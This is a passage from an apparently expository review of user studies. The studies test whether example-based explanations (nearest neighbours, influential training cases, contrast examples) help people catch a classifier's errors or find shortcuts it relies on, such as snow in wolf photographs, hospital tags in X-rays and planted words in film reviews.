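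*Play MNIST For Me!* (2020), an earlier paper from this series, reports two experiments with 349 participants. In both, people who saw examples rated the network's wrong answers as more correct than people who saw none did. If these ratings indicate whether people would accept an answer, examples increased acceptance only of wrong answers, which is the opposite of what the advocates' reply requires.

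However, people can find an error less incorrect and still think it is wrong, and an overseer would then reject it anyway. Ratings of right answers may have had little room to rise, since a neat 4 is easy to recognise. People may also have judged errors less harshly because the examples taught them something about how the network errs. If the neighbours of a badly written 7 are 1s that look just like it, the network's mistake becomes understandable. The examples also did not raise trust in the system as a whole. That trust depended on the error rate and began to fall once about 3 or 4% of the answers were wrong.

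The insulin study is harder to interpret. In a second experiment, van der Waa and colleagues gave 45 new participants advice that was correct two-thirds of the time. During practice, participants learned after each decision whether it was correct. In the test, those who saw examples accepted the advice significantly more often than those who saw no explanation, but they did not make significantly more correct decisions. The researchers conclude that explanations persuade people to follow advice even when it is wrong.

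With p at two-thirds, the formula above implies that accepting x percentage points more of the advice indiscriminately should raise correct decisions by x/3 points. If correct decisions had not risen, acceptance of wrong advice must have increased by twice as many points as acceptance of right advice, which would mean the examples had made people worse at telling the two apart. But the group with examples did make slightly more correct decisions than the others, and with about 15 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real gain of x/3. The data are compatible with an indiscriminate rise in acceptance, and perhaps even with people becoming slightly better at telling right advice from wrong. The examples may also have been unusually persuasive, because each one told participants that the same advice had "proved to be correct" in a similar situation.

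### Liking an explanation and deciding well with it

Trust ratings are a poor guide to whether people accept the right outputs. Buçinca and colleagues asked people whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients on a plate of food. A simulated AI gave recommendations that were right 75% of the time. For 65 participants, it explained each recommendation with four photographs of plates it classed as similar in one half of the session, and with a list of the ingredients it had recognised in the other half. Another 19 participants saw recommendations alone, and 18 had no AI.

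Participants preferred the ingredient lists (63% chose them) and trusted them more, with an average rating of 3.68 out of 5 against 3.44 for the examples. But they made better use of the examples. When the recommendation was wrong, they answered correctly 63% of the time with examples and only 48% with ingredient lists. When it was right, they answered correctly 78% of the time with examples and 81% with lists, which is not a significant difference. These rates give a d′ of about 1.1 for examples and 0.8 for lists. People without the AI were right only 46% of the time, so the examples seem to have helped even when the recommendation was wrong.

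In a separate experiment, 183 people had to predict the AI's answer instead of making their own decision. This time people trusted the examples more than the lists and preferred them, but predicted equally well with both (64%). The researchers think people favour whichever explanation takes less effort when they have to study it closely, but may skip the harder explanation and accept the recommendation when they only have to decide about the food. Whatever the cause, neither sceptics nor advocates can tell from high trust ratings whether people are accepting more errors or deciding well.

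Examples could expose errors in this study because they sometimes looked different from the plate being judged. In one case, the AI had mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, which a person could discover by comparing the plate with the examples. But people often missed such differences. In the prediction experiment, they judged wrong examples to be appropriate 47% of the time. The researchers also asked 11 people to think aloud while deciding. Many said that examples made errors easier to spot, yet they agreed with wrong recommendations more often when they saw examples. Some had not noticed that the plate differed from the examples, and others thought it was similar enough.

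*How Do Visual Explanations Foster End Users' Appropriate Trust in Machine Learning?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) provides the strongest evidence against the sceptics. In the study, 33 employees of an American national laboratory identified leaves with the help of a classifier. They decided whether to follow each of 27 recommendations, 20 of which were correct, in each of eight conditions. In six conditions, they also saw similar leaves from the training data, either as photographs or as charts of the leaves' measured features.

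With photographs, participants clearly got better at telling when the classifier was right, following more of its correct recommendations and fewer of its incorrect ones than they did without examples. In some conditions, nearly all their decisions were good. With charts, they also followed fewer incorrect recommendations, but there was no clear effect on how many correct ones they followed. Unlike many overseers, participants learned after every decision whether the classifier had been right, and they saw examples of similar leaves from other species, so they could compare the new leaf with the alternatives.

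The difference between photographs and charts suggests that participants used the photographs like a field guide, working out for themselves which species the leaf belonged to. The charts showed the features that the classifier used, while the photographs also showed many details that it did not use. If participants had been trying to follow the classifier's reasoning, the charts should have been at least as useful, although Yang and colleagues note that they were hard to read. Identifying the species independently is a good way to catch a wrong answer, but someone who compared a wolf on snow with five other wolves on snow would confirm that it was a wolf without learning whether the classifier had relied on the snow.

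## Whether examples help people catch wrong answers

The leaf experiment suggests that people use similar cases like a field guide. If so, examples should help most when a person can see how the correct class differs from the one the model chose. Several other experiments bear on this, and in most of them people accepted or rejected a model's answers or predicted when the model would be wrong.

### Everyday objects and dog breeds

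In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 lay people to judge whether an image classifier's labels were correct. About half judged labels for photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 mostly everyday categories, and the rest judged labels for photographs of 120 dog breeds. Each participant saw a photograph, the classifier's label and its confidence score. One group saw nothing else. Three groups also saw a heatmap, made with a different method for each group, and a fifth group also saw the three nearest neighbours from the class the classifier had chosen.

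The classifier had labelled only a third of the photographs correctly. It had mislabelled another third, and the rest were adversarial photographs, which the researchers had altered very slightly to make it fail. Before every question, all participants saw a short definition of the label and three random photographs of that class. The experiment therefore measured what nearest neighbours add for people who already have some idea of what the class looks like.

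On ImageNet, people judged 76.08% of the labels correctly with neighbours and 72.44% with confidence scores alone. The heatmap groups scored between 72.06% and 73.85%. People did statistically significantly better with neighbours than with two of the three heatmaps, and the spread of the scores suggests that the advantage over confidence scores alone was borderline. On dog breeds, neighbours significantly lowered accuracy, from 61.71% to 57.20%. Both figures are below the roughly 67% that a person would have scored by rejecting every label.

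On ImageNet, the neighbours often exposed an error by looking different from the photograph. For example, when the classifier called a bee eater a lorikeet, the neighbours showed the lorikeet's blue and orange pattern, which the bee eater lacks. The neighbours also helped people accept correct labels that had low confidence scores, such as one for a photograph of partly hidden African hunting dogs. Errors are harder to spot with dog breeds because the classifier tends to confuse breeds that look alike. If it calls an Eskimo dog a malamute, the closest malamutes in the training data look much like the Eskimo dog, and most people don't know what difference to look for.

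The adversarial photographs made this worse. Nguyen and colleagues' averages imply that people rejected about 68% of the adversarial dog labels with confidence scores alone, but about 58% with neighbours. The alteration often changed the label to a very similar breed, for instance from collie to Shetland sheepdog. The software then searched only among Shetland sheepdogs for the closest match, so it showed people the strongest available evidence for the wrong label. On adversarial ImageNet photographs, where the wrong class was easier to tell from the right one, neighbours raised the rejection rate by about four percentage points.

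The researchers repeated the ImageNet task with 11 experts in machine learning. The six who saw neighbours averaged 76.67%, and the five who saw heatmaps averaged 68.00%. Both groups were very small, and no expert group saw confidence scores alone. The experts who saw neighbours did no better than the lay people who saw them, so knowing how the method works seems to have added little.

### Higher accuracy with fewer errors caught

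The dog result reverses if natural photographs count in proportion to how often they occur. Nguyen and colleagues had sorted these photographs into six groups, according to whether the label was correct and whether the photograph was easy, medium or hard, which they defined by the classifier's confidence. They then calculated

accuracy = sum over the six groups of (share of all photographs in the group) × (accuracy on the group)

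With this weighting, people with neighbours were right about 82.88% of the dog labels. This was better than any other group and better than the AI alone, which scored 81.14%. (The "AI alone" is a simple rule that accepts any label with a confidence score of at least 50%.)

Correct labels with high confidence make up 70.93% of the dog photographs, so they largely determine the weighted accuracy. People accepted 97.46% of these labels with neighbours and 86.67% with confidence scores alone, which adds about 0.71 × 10.8 ≈ 7.7 percentage points to that accuracy. But when all six groups count equally, people caught fewer errors with neighbours, rejecting 33.01% of the wrong labels compared with 41.71% without. Their d′, a measure of how well they told correct labels from wrong ones, fell slightly from 0.47 to 0.39.

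The neighbours therefore made people accept more labels without making them better at telling right labels from wrong ones. Their accuracy rose only because most of the labels were right, as in the formula x(2p − 1). This is useful for sorting dog photographs but bad for an overseer who has to catch the classifier's errors.

### Neighbours from several classes

A display limited to the predicted class can only show evidence for the label. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *PCNN*, added contrast examples, which are cases from classes that the model did not choose. The name stands for "probable-class nearest neighbours", and the method also uses these neighbours to correct the classifier:

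1. The classifier gives every class a probability, and the software keeps the ten most probable classes.
2. From each of these classes, the software takes the training photograph closest to the new one.
3. A second network, the comparator, looks at the new photograph beside each neighbour and gives a score between 0 and 1 for whether the two belong to the same class.
4. The software multiplies each class's probability by its comparator score, and the class with the highest product becomes the new label.

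In one example, the classifier gave a photograph of a lazuli bunting a 57% probability of being an indigo bunting, 24% of being a blue grosbeak and only 16% of being a lazuli bunting. The comparator scores were 0.00, 0.36 and 0.98. Multiplying each probability by its comparator score gives 0, 0.09 and 0.16, so the method chose the correct label. The researchers had trained the comparator on pairs from the same class and on pairs from different classes that were hard for the classifier to separate, which forced it to learn small differences. The method raised the accuracy of their best bird classifier from 85.83% to 88.59%.

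They then tested the neighbours on 60 lay people, who accepted or rejected bird labels, about half of them wrong. Everyone saw five training photographs with each label. For 33 participants, all five came from the predicted class, and for the other 27, one came from each of the five most probable classes. Showing photographs from five classes more than doubled the share of wrong labels that people rejected, from 22.28% to 49.31%, but lowered the share of correct labels that they accepted, from 90.99% to 79.78%. Overall accuracy rose from 54.55% to 64.58%.

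Much of this change was a general move towards rejecting labels, although d′ did improve from 0.58 to 0.82. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how many labels are wrong. If w is the share of wrong labels and people behave as they did in the experiment, contrast examples change accuracy, in percentage points, by

27.0·w − 11.2·(1 − w)

Contrast examples improve people's overall accuracy only if more than about 29% of the labels are wrong. The classifier in the experiment normally mislabels about 11% of bird photographs, and at that rate the examples would lower people's accuracy by about 7 points. They would still be worth using if missing an error is much worse than raising a false alarm.

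Another remedy is to mark which regions of the photographs match. In *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (2022), Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen built two classifiers that compare a new photograph with training photographs. Each classifier finds the 50 closest training photographs, divides every photograph into 49 patches, and re-ranks the 50 by the five pairs of patches that best match between each one and the new photograph. It then predicts the most common class among the top 20. Participants saw up to five of these training photographs, all from the predicted class, with boxes around the matching patches.

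The experiment had about 60 participants for each type of explanation, and half of the labels were wrong. On birds, participants judged 69.72% of the labels correctly with the better of the two methods. With the same kind of display but no boxes, the figure was 65.72%, so the boxes seem to have helped. People with the boxes rejected 53.45% of the wrong labels, compared with 41.22% for people with no explanation and 33.22% for people with ordinary nearest neighbours. The researchers suggest that people doubted some labels because the boxes marked background or other uninformative patches. If so, people reacted to signs of a wrong reason, though the experiment did not test this directly.

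The table compares the results on natural photographs, with d′ calculated from the group averages.

| Task | What people saw | Wrong labels rejected | Correct labels accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (2021) | Confidence score only | 60.8% | 85.6% | 1.34 |
| ImageNet (2021) | Three neighbours, predicted class | 63.3% | 89.3% | 1.58 |
| Dog breeds (2021) | Confidence score only | 41.7% | 75.1% | 0.47 |
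| Dog breeds (2021) | Three neighbours, predicted class | 33.0% | 79.6% | 0.39 |
| Birds (2022) | No explanation | 41.2% | 89.9% | 1.05 |
| Birds (2022) | Up to five neighbours, predicted class | 33.2% | 96.3% | 1.35 |
| Birds (2022) | Neighbours with matching regions | 53.5% | 86.0% | 1.17 |
| Birds (2023) | Five neighbours, predicted class | 22.3% | 91.0% | 0.58 |
| Birds (2023) | One neighbour from each of five classes | 49.3% | 79.8% | 0.82 |

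In the 2022 bird experiment, the people shown ordinary neighbours caught the fewest errors but had the highest d′. By this measure they could tell right labels from wrong ones quite well, and they missed errors because they accepted nearly every label. The comparison is rough because each group judged a different classifier's labels on different photographs, and because d′ is less reliable when a rate is as extreme as 96.3%.

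The same weakness affects the 2022 results on ImageNet, where people with no explanation scored 81.56% and people shown ordinary neighbours scored 75.76%. The group with no explanation may have had easier photographs, which could explain why this result seems to contradict the 2021 experiment. The 2021 experiment is better evidence on this point because all its groups judged the same classifier.

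### Predicting the classifier's answer

An overseer who could predict a classifier's mistakes would know when to check it. Without explanations, people are bad at this because they assume the classifier will choose the same category they would. Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian teaching*, showed people a photograph and two categories, such as a barn and a flagpole, and asked which one the classifier had chosen. Participants who saw no explanations correctly predicted the classifier's answer 85.26% of the time when it was right but only 32.54% when it was wrong.

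The researchers wanted examples that would shift this assumption. Instead of taking nearest neighbours, they used a simulated learner, which was a copy of the classifier with a new final layer, and chose examples that would lead the learner to the classifier's answer:

P(choosing a set of examples) ∝ P(the learner gives the classifier's answer | the examples, the new photograph)

Each set contrasted two examples from one category with two from the other. With these examples and heatmaps together, participants predicted the classifier's wrong answers 43.98% of the time and its right answers 78.90% of the time. The d′ for telling errors from correct answers hardly changed (0.60 without explanations, 0.65 with them), so people mostly became more inclined to expect an error. Heatmaps helped people detect errors in familiar categories, while examples helped them predict correct answers in unfamiliar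 ones.

*Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images* (Folke, Li and colleagues, 2021) used a similar method with 160 participants. It included unaltered photographs that classifiers confidently mislabel, such as an accordion labelled a breastplate. The regression results imply that a typical participant with no explanation predicted about 26% of these errors. Examples raised this to about 35% and heatmaps to about 49%. The coefficient for heatmaps (1.01) is about twice the one for examples (0.46), although the paper describes the benefit of heatmaps as about four times as large. Showing both together worked slightly worse than heatmaps alone.

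Examples also made people doubt the classifier when it was right. The same regression implies that, on ordinary photographs the classifier got right, people predicted correctly about 97% of the time with no explanation, 88% with examples and 95% with heatmaps. The resulting d′ is about 1.3 with no explanation, 0.8 with examples and 1.6 with heatmaps. In this experiment, people with examples caught more errors but were worse at telling errors from correct answers, even though the examples included a contrast.

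Feedback may help people make better use of neighbours. In *Won't You See My Neighbor?*, Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022) asked 149 people to predict whether a classifier would label each photograph as related to baseball, and showed them the classifier's label after every prediction. In the last of three rounds, people who saw each photograph's four nearest neighbours predicted 14.3 of 20 labels correctly, against 12.8 for people who saw only the photograph. The difference is clear, but the classifier was right on 14 of the 20, so anyone who recognised baseball and always expected the correct label would have done almost as well as the group that saw neighbours.

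Seeing the neighbours also made people's own judgements less accurate. Participants judged whether each photograph was about baseball. Those shown neighbours were 98.9% correct before seeing any and about 93% correct afterwards, while the control group stayed at about 98%. The researchers had deliberately chosen photographs whose neighbours often belonged to the other class, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary use. It is still a concern for oversight, because people who start to see photographs as the classifier does are less able to notice its errors.

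### How people come to override a model

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 26 people to think aloud while they made decisions with a model's help. Half judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and half guessed a person's profession from a short biography. Each participant first judged 16 cases alone, then judged them again with the model's predictions, 10 of which were right. For eight cases, an explanation showed how much each feature or word had contributed to the prediction. For the other eight, it showed the two nearest neighbours from the training data, with the model's prediction and the true answer for each.

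The researchers identified three ways participants came to override the model. Some already had a strong view of the answer. For instance, a participant who knew about truck drivers' pay ignored a prediction that contradicted what they knew. Others thought part of the explanation was wrong, such as too much weight on a person's age. Others noticed a sign that the model was unreliable on cases of this kind, and the two explanations differed most in this third way.

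Participants shown examples could easily see the sign, because they could check whether the model had been right about the two similar people. Across both tasks, they reached the correct answer in 20 of the 23 decisions where the model was wrong about the new case and both similar people. They did so in only 9 of the 33 where it was wrong about the new case but right about both similar people. The sign also gave no false alarms, since the model was never wrong about both similar people when it was right about the new case.

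Examples could also teach people what to look for. One participant rejected the model's guess of "teacher" because the biography mentioned prestigious art venues, as did its two neighbours, which were both biographies of professors. By contrast, feature weights tended to distract people from their own view. Several participants who had been right on their own then accepted a wrong prediction because the explanation seemed plausible or because they felt unsure.

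Participants' accuracy on the income task was 61.1% without the model, 60.6% with feature weights and 71.1% with examples. On the biographies task, it was 60.0%, 64.4% and 71.2%. The model alone was right on 62.5% of the cases, and copying the neighbours' true answers gives about 60% on these tasks, so participants must have combined several sources of information. With 13 people per task, the gain from examples over no help was significant for biographies and marginally significant for income. Chen and colleagues call these statistics exploratory. The experiment did not test predictions without explanations, so some of the gain may come from the predictions themselves. Although participants were more accurate with examples, 11 preferred feature weights and 10 preferred examples.

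### Why catching wrong answers is easier

The successes in these experiments depended partly on what people already knew. Neighbours helped people on ImageNet, where most people know what the objects look like, but not on dog breeds. Familiarity with a category does not seem to be enough, though. In the 2021 dog experiment, participants who saw neighbours judged 56.35% of the labels correctly when they said they knew the breed and 57.75% when they said they did not. Someone may know what a malamute is and still be unable to tell it from an Eskimo dog.

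Contrast examples can supply some of this missing knowledge by showing the alternatives side by side, and volunteers in the 2023 bird experiment caught more than twice as many errors with them. The true answers in Chen and colleagues' display also supplied some, because they could contradict the model's prediction. Neither fully makes up for a lack of knowledge. The five participants in the bird experiment who did worst on their own improved from 43.8% to 52.5% with examples, but would still have done better by always accepting the model's prediction. Folke and colleagues' results also suggest that a contrast can create as many doubts about right answers as about wrong ones.

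In all these experiments, people could check something, such as whether the bird in the photograph matched the label "lorikeet". When the snow detector correctly labels a wolf on snow, the label does match the animal, and knowing more about the animals only makes the overseer more certain. The sign that Chen and colleagues' participants used would usually be missing too, because the model also labels the other wolves on snow correctly.

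Contrast examples could in principle reveal that a model relies on snow. Suppose the display shows the five nearest huskies as well as the five nearest wolves. If the model relies on snow, the collection's ten huskies on snow would be the nearest huskies to the new photograph, so the five shown would probably all be on snow. If the model relies on the animal's appearance, the display would usually include no huskies on snow, because only 2% of the huskies are. Five huskies on snow would therefore be strong evidence of the shortcut. But an overseer who is checking the label, and does not know how rare such huskies are in the training data, would see two rows of animals in the same scenery. The overseer would probably find the comparison especially fair and conclude that the new animal clearly belongs with the wolves.

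## Whether people can find a shortcut they were not told about

An overseer who already suspected that the model relied on the snow would interpret those two rows of animals differently, and might check how rare huskies on snow are in the training data. The conditional view, which builds on this difference, is that examples can confirm a shortcut that an overseer suspects and can see, but will not reveal one the overseer does not suspect.

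Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) reached this view in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* while trying to resolve a conflict in earlier research. Explanations had exposed a shortcut in several demonstrations, including the one with the wolves, but people in user studies kept struggling to find shortcuts this way. Adebayo and colleagues point out that in the successful cases people had often suspected or known about the shortcut beforehand. They conclude that explanations can reveal a visible shortcut, "provided the signal is known ahead of time by the practitioner".

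Adebayo and colleagues give the example of an engineer who receives a model that detects arthritis in knee X-rays. Unknown to her, the model relies on a hospital's tag in the image. To discover this from influential examples, she has to pick an X-ray with a tag and then notice that the top-ranked training X-rays have tags too. Someone looking for tags would notice this easily, but she has no reason to pick a tagged X-ray unless she is already worried about tags. The researchers regard the choice of X-ray as the critical step.

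### A tag, stripes and a blur

To test the view, the researchers created models with a known fault. They used photographs of ten dog breeds, X-rays of knees, and X-rays of hands, from which a model estimates a child's stage of bone development. For each faulty model, they altered the training images of a single class by pasting on a hospital tag reading "MGH", adding vertical stripes, or blurring the background. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag marked children who had not reached puberty.

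A model trained on such images might still ignore the tag, so Adebayo and colleagues measured each model's reliance with a "spurious score":

score = P(the answer with the tag is "pre-puberty" | the answer without the tag was something else)

The researchers called a model faulty if its score was above 0.85 and sound if it was below 0.1 for every class and all three signals. Suppose a model gives 160 untagged X-rays an answer other than "pre-puberty". It counts as faulty if at least 137 of those answers change to "pre-puberty" when the researchers paste on the tag, and can count as sound only if fewer than 16 do. The study therefore compares models that rely on a shortcut almost completely with models that hardly use it. A model that uses the shortcut only some of the time would probably be harder to catch.

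The researchers then ranked the training images with influence functions. Because influence functions are inaccurate for deep networks, the researchers trained a simpler linear model to imitate each network and computed the influence for that copy. The copies' outputs had a correlation of 0.87 with the originals', so the rankings explain the networks only approximately.

When the test image carried the planted signal, more of the top-ranked training images carried it for faulty models than for sound ones. This was true of all three signals, even the blur, which was hard to detect with heatmaps and concept scores when the researchers tested for it directly. Advocates of explanation by example would expect this result, but a person might well overlook a slightly blurred background. When the test image lacked the signal, the researchers found no significant difference between sound and faulty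 models in how many of the top-ranked images came from the right class.

### What 200 people recommended

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge sound and faulty classifiers of dog breeds. About half had trained a model before, and 99 had limited or no familiarity with machine learning. The researchers randomly split them into two groups and warned only one group about possible shortcuts. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each model for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

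| What people saw | Blinded: sound model | Blinded: faulty model | Informed: sound model | Informed: faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Influential examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Blinded participants who saw only predictions rated both models 4, and those who saw influential examples rated both 3. The examples made people more cautious but didn't help them tell the two models apart. The lower ratings also count against the sceptics' expectation that a row of similar cases makes people more accepting. People may look at examples more critically when they have to approve a whole model than when they accept or reject a single answer.

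Adebayo and colleagues count all three explanations as failures for the blinded group, because people did not clearly reject the faulty model in any condition. It seems fairer to judge the explanations by whether people rated the faulty model lower than the sound one. With heatmaps and concept scores, the blinded group rated the faulty model one point lower, so these explanations may have helped a little. With influential examples, the group rated both models the same.

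Participants who had been warned about shortcuts and saw examples gave both the faulty model and the sound one a 3. If the examples had confirmed a suspicion, these participants should have rated the faulty model lower. Warned participants who saw only predictions rated the faulty model higher than the sound one, so the examples may have helped, but their effect on ratings of the faulty model was not statistically significant. The claim that examples can confirm a suspected shortcut therefore rests on the researchers' measurements of the rankings, and their participants' ratings did not support it.

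Only informed participants with concept scores rejected the faulty model, giving it a median rating of 2. To get a concept score, someone collects pictures that show a concept, such as images with tags, and the method measures how strongly the model's score for a class responds to that concept. An overseer who suspects the tag can then check a single bar on a chart. With examples, they have to look through the training images, count the tags and decide how many are too many.

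Medians on a five-point scale are coarse, and the researchers statistically compared the explanations with one another and with the control, but not the sound model with the faulty one. The examples could have produced a small difference that these figures do not show, but are unlikely to have produced a large one.

### A measure that rewards the shortcut

Software could score the examples so that the result does not depend on what people notice. One candidate is the same-class measure, which Hanawa and colleagues proposed in 2020 for judging explanations by example:

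same-class measure = (top-ranked training cases from the test case's true class) / (all top-ranked training cases)

If a model has learned what a pre-pubescent hand looks like, the training cases that most influence its judgement of such a hand should mostly show other pre-pubescent hands. A high share of such hands therefore seems to be a sign that the model is working properly.

Adebayo and colleagues found that the measure can improve when a model uses a shortcut. For a tagged X-ray of a child who has not reached puberty, a sound model has to go by the bones, which look similar in neighbouring age groups. Perhaps seven of the ten most influential X-rays show the right stage and three show the next one, so the measure is 0.7. For a model that relies on the tag, the ten most influential X-rays all have tags, and every tagged X-ray in the training data belongs to the pre-puberty class. The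 measure rises to 1.0 because the model ignores the bones. In experiments with X-rays of hands and knees, the measure was higher for the faulty models, and the researchers warn that it could give "illusory confidence".

The same measure could expose the fault if someone pasted the tag onto a teenager's X-ray. The faulty model would predict "pre-puberty", the cases that most supported this prediction would be tagged X-rays of younger children, and the measure would fall towards zero. But only someone who already suspected the tag would think to try this.

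Researchers also use tests of this kind to choose an explanation method. Bacha and George, who studied the sheep with red squares, chose theirs partly because it had done well on a same-class test. That is reasonable when the model is known to be sound, since examples from the wrong class would be confusing, but doing well on the test is no evidence that a method would reveal a fault in the model.

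Cardozo, Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that existing ways of evaluating explanations have serious weaknesses, and that some methods may be able to detect unknown shortcuts. They call for new techniques that use the information in explanations. Explanations could contain this information even if people overlook it, so the reply does not contradict the ratings given by the 200 participants.

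### Which cases the overseer looks at

Suppose that 2% of the knee X-rays carry the tag, and that the engineer examines 20 at random. The probability that she sees at least one tagged X-ray is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33

Two times out of three, she sees no tag, however carefully she studies the examples. She could easily dismiss a single tagged X-ray as an oddity, and the probability of seeing two or more is only 6%. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, she would have to examine 149 X-rays, plus 745 training images if the software showed five examples for each. A colleague who suspected the tag could search for tagged X-rays and look at three or four.

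An overseer could see a common shortcut many times without suspecting that the model relies on it. Half of the 400 new pictures of wolves and huskies show snow, so 20 random pictures would include about ten with snow, but snow is ordinary in a photograph of a wolf.

The most informative cases are those where the shortcut and the correct label disagree, such as huskies on snow. *UNMASK*, a tool that looks for shortcuts in text classifiers, uses such cases to screen each candidate feature. Applied to the snow, its method would take all the photographs that show snow but not a wolf, and calculate how often the model answers "wolf":

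r = P(answer is "wolf" | snow is present, true label is not "wolf")

It would then compare this rate with the rate for photographs without snow. If the model labelled eight of the ten huskies on snow as wolves, but only five of the 490 other huskies, the rates would be 80% and 1%, and a standard test of two proportions would flag the snow. A program can screen many features, so it matters little if cases that reveal a shortcut are rare. But it needs a list of features to screen, which in effect means that someone must already suspect them.

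People can sometimes find a shortcut they did not suspect by asking why the model made an error. Bacha and George found the red-square shortcut by asking why the model had called a sheep a cow, even though the sheep image contained no red squares. Adebayo and colleagues' condition that the test case must contain the shortcut is therefore too strict for shortcuts that cause visible errors. The condition is more plausible when the model is right for the wrong reason on every case the overseer has.

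An overseer who doesn't suspect a shortcut may also not look closely at the explanations. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) describes a user study with an attention test hidden in the AI's explanations. Of the participants who were shown the test, 87% missed it. The researchers concede that they hid it too well, and participants who only glanced at the explanations still took the task seriously. Many could apparently solve the task from the data and the AI's suggestion. That is a sensible way to judge whether an answer is right, but someone who works this way will rarely notice a small tag in the third of five training images.

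### Marking what made an example influential

Even with the right test case, an overseer still has to work out which of the examples' many shared features mattered. Pezeshkpour and colleagues tried to solve this by combining examples with heatmaps. Their method, training feature attribution, finds the influential training cases and then marks the parts of those cases that made them influential. In one version, it treats the influence score as a function of the words in the training text and takes the gradient:

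importance of word k in training text z = ∂ influence(z, t) / ∂ (word k)

Here t is the test text, and the program represents each word as a list of numbers so that it can take the derivative. A word is important if a small change to its numbers would greatly change how much the training text influenced the answer. The overseer sees the influential texts with the important words highlighted.

Nine graduate students who worked on language processing and machine learning took part in the test. The researchers had planted words in film reviews so that the words practically determined the label in the training data but were useless in the test data. One version added six neutral adjectives, such as "cinematic" and "mysterious", to positive reviews. Others used common first names or pronouns. Each student did three tasks, one with influential reviews alone, one with heatmaps of the test review,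 and one with the combination. In each task, the student saw ten reviews that the model had misclassified and tried to name the planted words. Students could also type in their own text to see how the model classified it.

| What students saw | Planted words identified | Texts tried on the model | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influential reviews | 3.7% | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Heatmaps | 31.6% | 22.1 | 8.2 |
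| Influential reviews with important words marked | 47.0% | 28.6 | 10.1 |

With influential reviews alone, the students found almost nothing. Pezeshkpour and colleagues report that they mostly gave up early, and attribute this to the effort of working out why a long review was influential. The students spent nearly as much time on this task as on the one with heatmaps but tried fewer than a third as many texts, so they probably spent most of their time reading. When "mysterious" is highlighted, a student can add the word to a negative review and see whether the label changes, but with nothing highlighted in a 300-word review, there are hundreds of possible experiments to choose from.

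The study had only nine participants, so each percentage is an average of nine scores. An average of 3.7% could mean that one student found two of six planted words and the other eight found none. If scores typically varied by about 35 percentage points between students, the difference between two such averages would have a standard error of about 16 points. The combination's 15-point advantage over heatmaps could then easily be due to chance, though its 43-point advantage over influential reviews alone probably could not.

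The researchers had told these students that the shortcut consisted of particular words whose presence or absence correlated with the label, and had given them only reviews that the model got wrong. The students therefore knew what kind of thing to look for and had suitable test cases. They still failed when they had only examples, which is strong evidence that examples alone are not enough to find such a shortcut, at least in long texts.

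### What researchers found for themselves

Pezeshkpour and colleagues also tried the methods on existing datasets, two with known shortcuts and two in which they looked for new ones. One of the known shortcuts was the numerical ratings in film reviews. When they replaced each rating with its opposite, such as 9 for 1, 34% of the predictions flipped, which confirmed that the model used the ratings. Heatmaps alone put a rating among the top five words for 78% of the test reviews, and the combined method did so for 99%. Heatmaps do well here because every test review contained a rating that they could mark.

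Word overlap between two sentences is harder to show with a heatmap, because in each diagnostic pair every word of the second sentence also appears in the first. The training pairs are more varied, so highlighting a shared word there is informative. The best version of the combined method, which chose the training pairs that were nearest neighbours in the model's internal representation, highlighted a shared word 80.9% of the time. The best version that chose pairs by influence did so 39.5% of the time. This result is part of the limited evidence that nearest neighbours can reveal a shortcut at least as well as influential cases do.

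The other two datasets are a better test of the conditional view because the researchers did not know in advance what they would find. One consisted of tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive or non-toxic. Earlier research had shown that models trained on such data tend to overrate the toxicity of tweets in African-American English. Pezeshkpour and colleagues studied the influential training tweets for correct and incorrect predictions and found nothing odd. Heatmaps and the combined method then highlighted words and symbols such as "you", "@" and "!". Hiding "you" changed the prediction for 13.6% of the tweets that contained it, and hiding "!" changed it for 7.6%, compared with 1.8% for a random word.

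On the last dataset, which had yes-or-no questions about passages, examples alone did reveal something new. The researchers looked at questions the model had answered wrongly and saw that the influential training questions often had the same form, such as "Is X the same as Y?". They then changed test questions of this form to "Is X and Y the same?", which should not have affected the answers, but 10% of them changed. Changing the questions to "Is X different from Y?" should have reversed every answer but reversed only 23%. The model's answers evidently depended too little on what the questions meant.

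This counts against a strict reading of the conditional view, because nobody had told the researchers to look at the form of the questions. But they had advantages over an ordinary overseer. They were specialists searching for shortcuts, they started from wrong answers, and the examples were short questions in which a repeated form is easy to see.

### Smaller pieces of text and regions of images

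*Influence Functions for Sequence Tagging Models* (Jain, Wallace and colleagues, 2022) narrows the examples down in another way. It studies models that label individual words, such as the names of people, places and organisations in a news story. A training sentence may contain a dozen labels, and the influence of the whole sentence mixes the effects of all of them. Jain and colleagues therefore estimate segment influence, which is how much the loss on one labelled stretch of the test sentence would change if the labels for one stretch of a training sentence were missing. They use the usual influence formula, but take the gradients for the two stretches instead of the whole sentences.

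To test segment influence, they planted an artificial word in the training data so that the model learned to label whatever came after it as a person. For each test sentence with the planted word, they looked for the training word that had most influenced the label. Segment influence always led to a word right next to the planted one. Ordinary influence ranked a sentence with the planted word first only 26.3% of the time. Looking for the nearest neighbours of the single word also worked, so the gain seems to come from comparing smaller pieces rather than from the influence formula itself.

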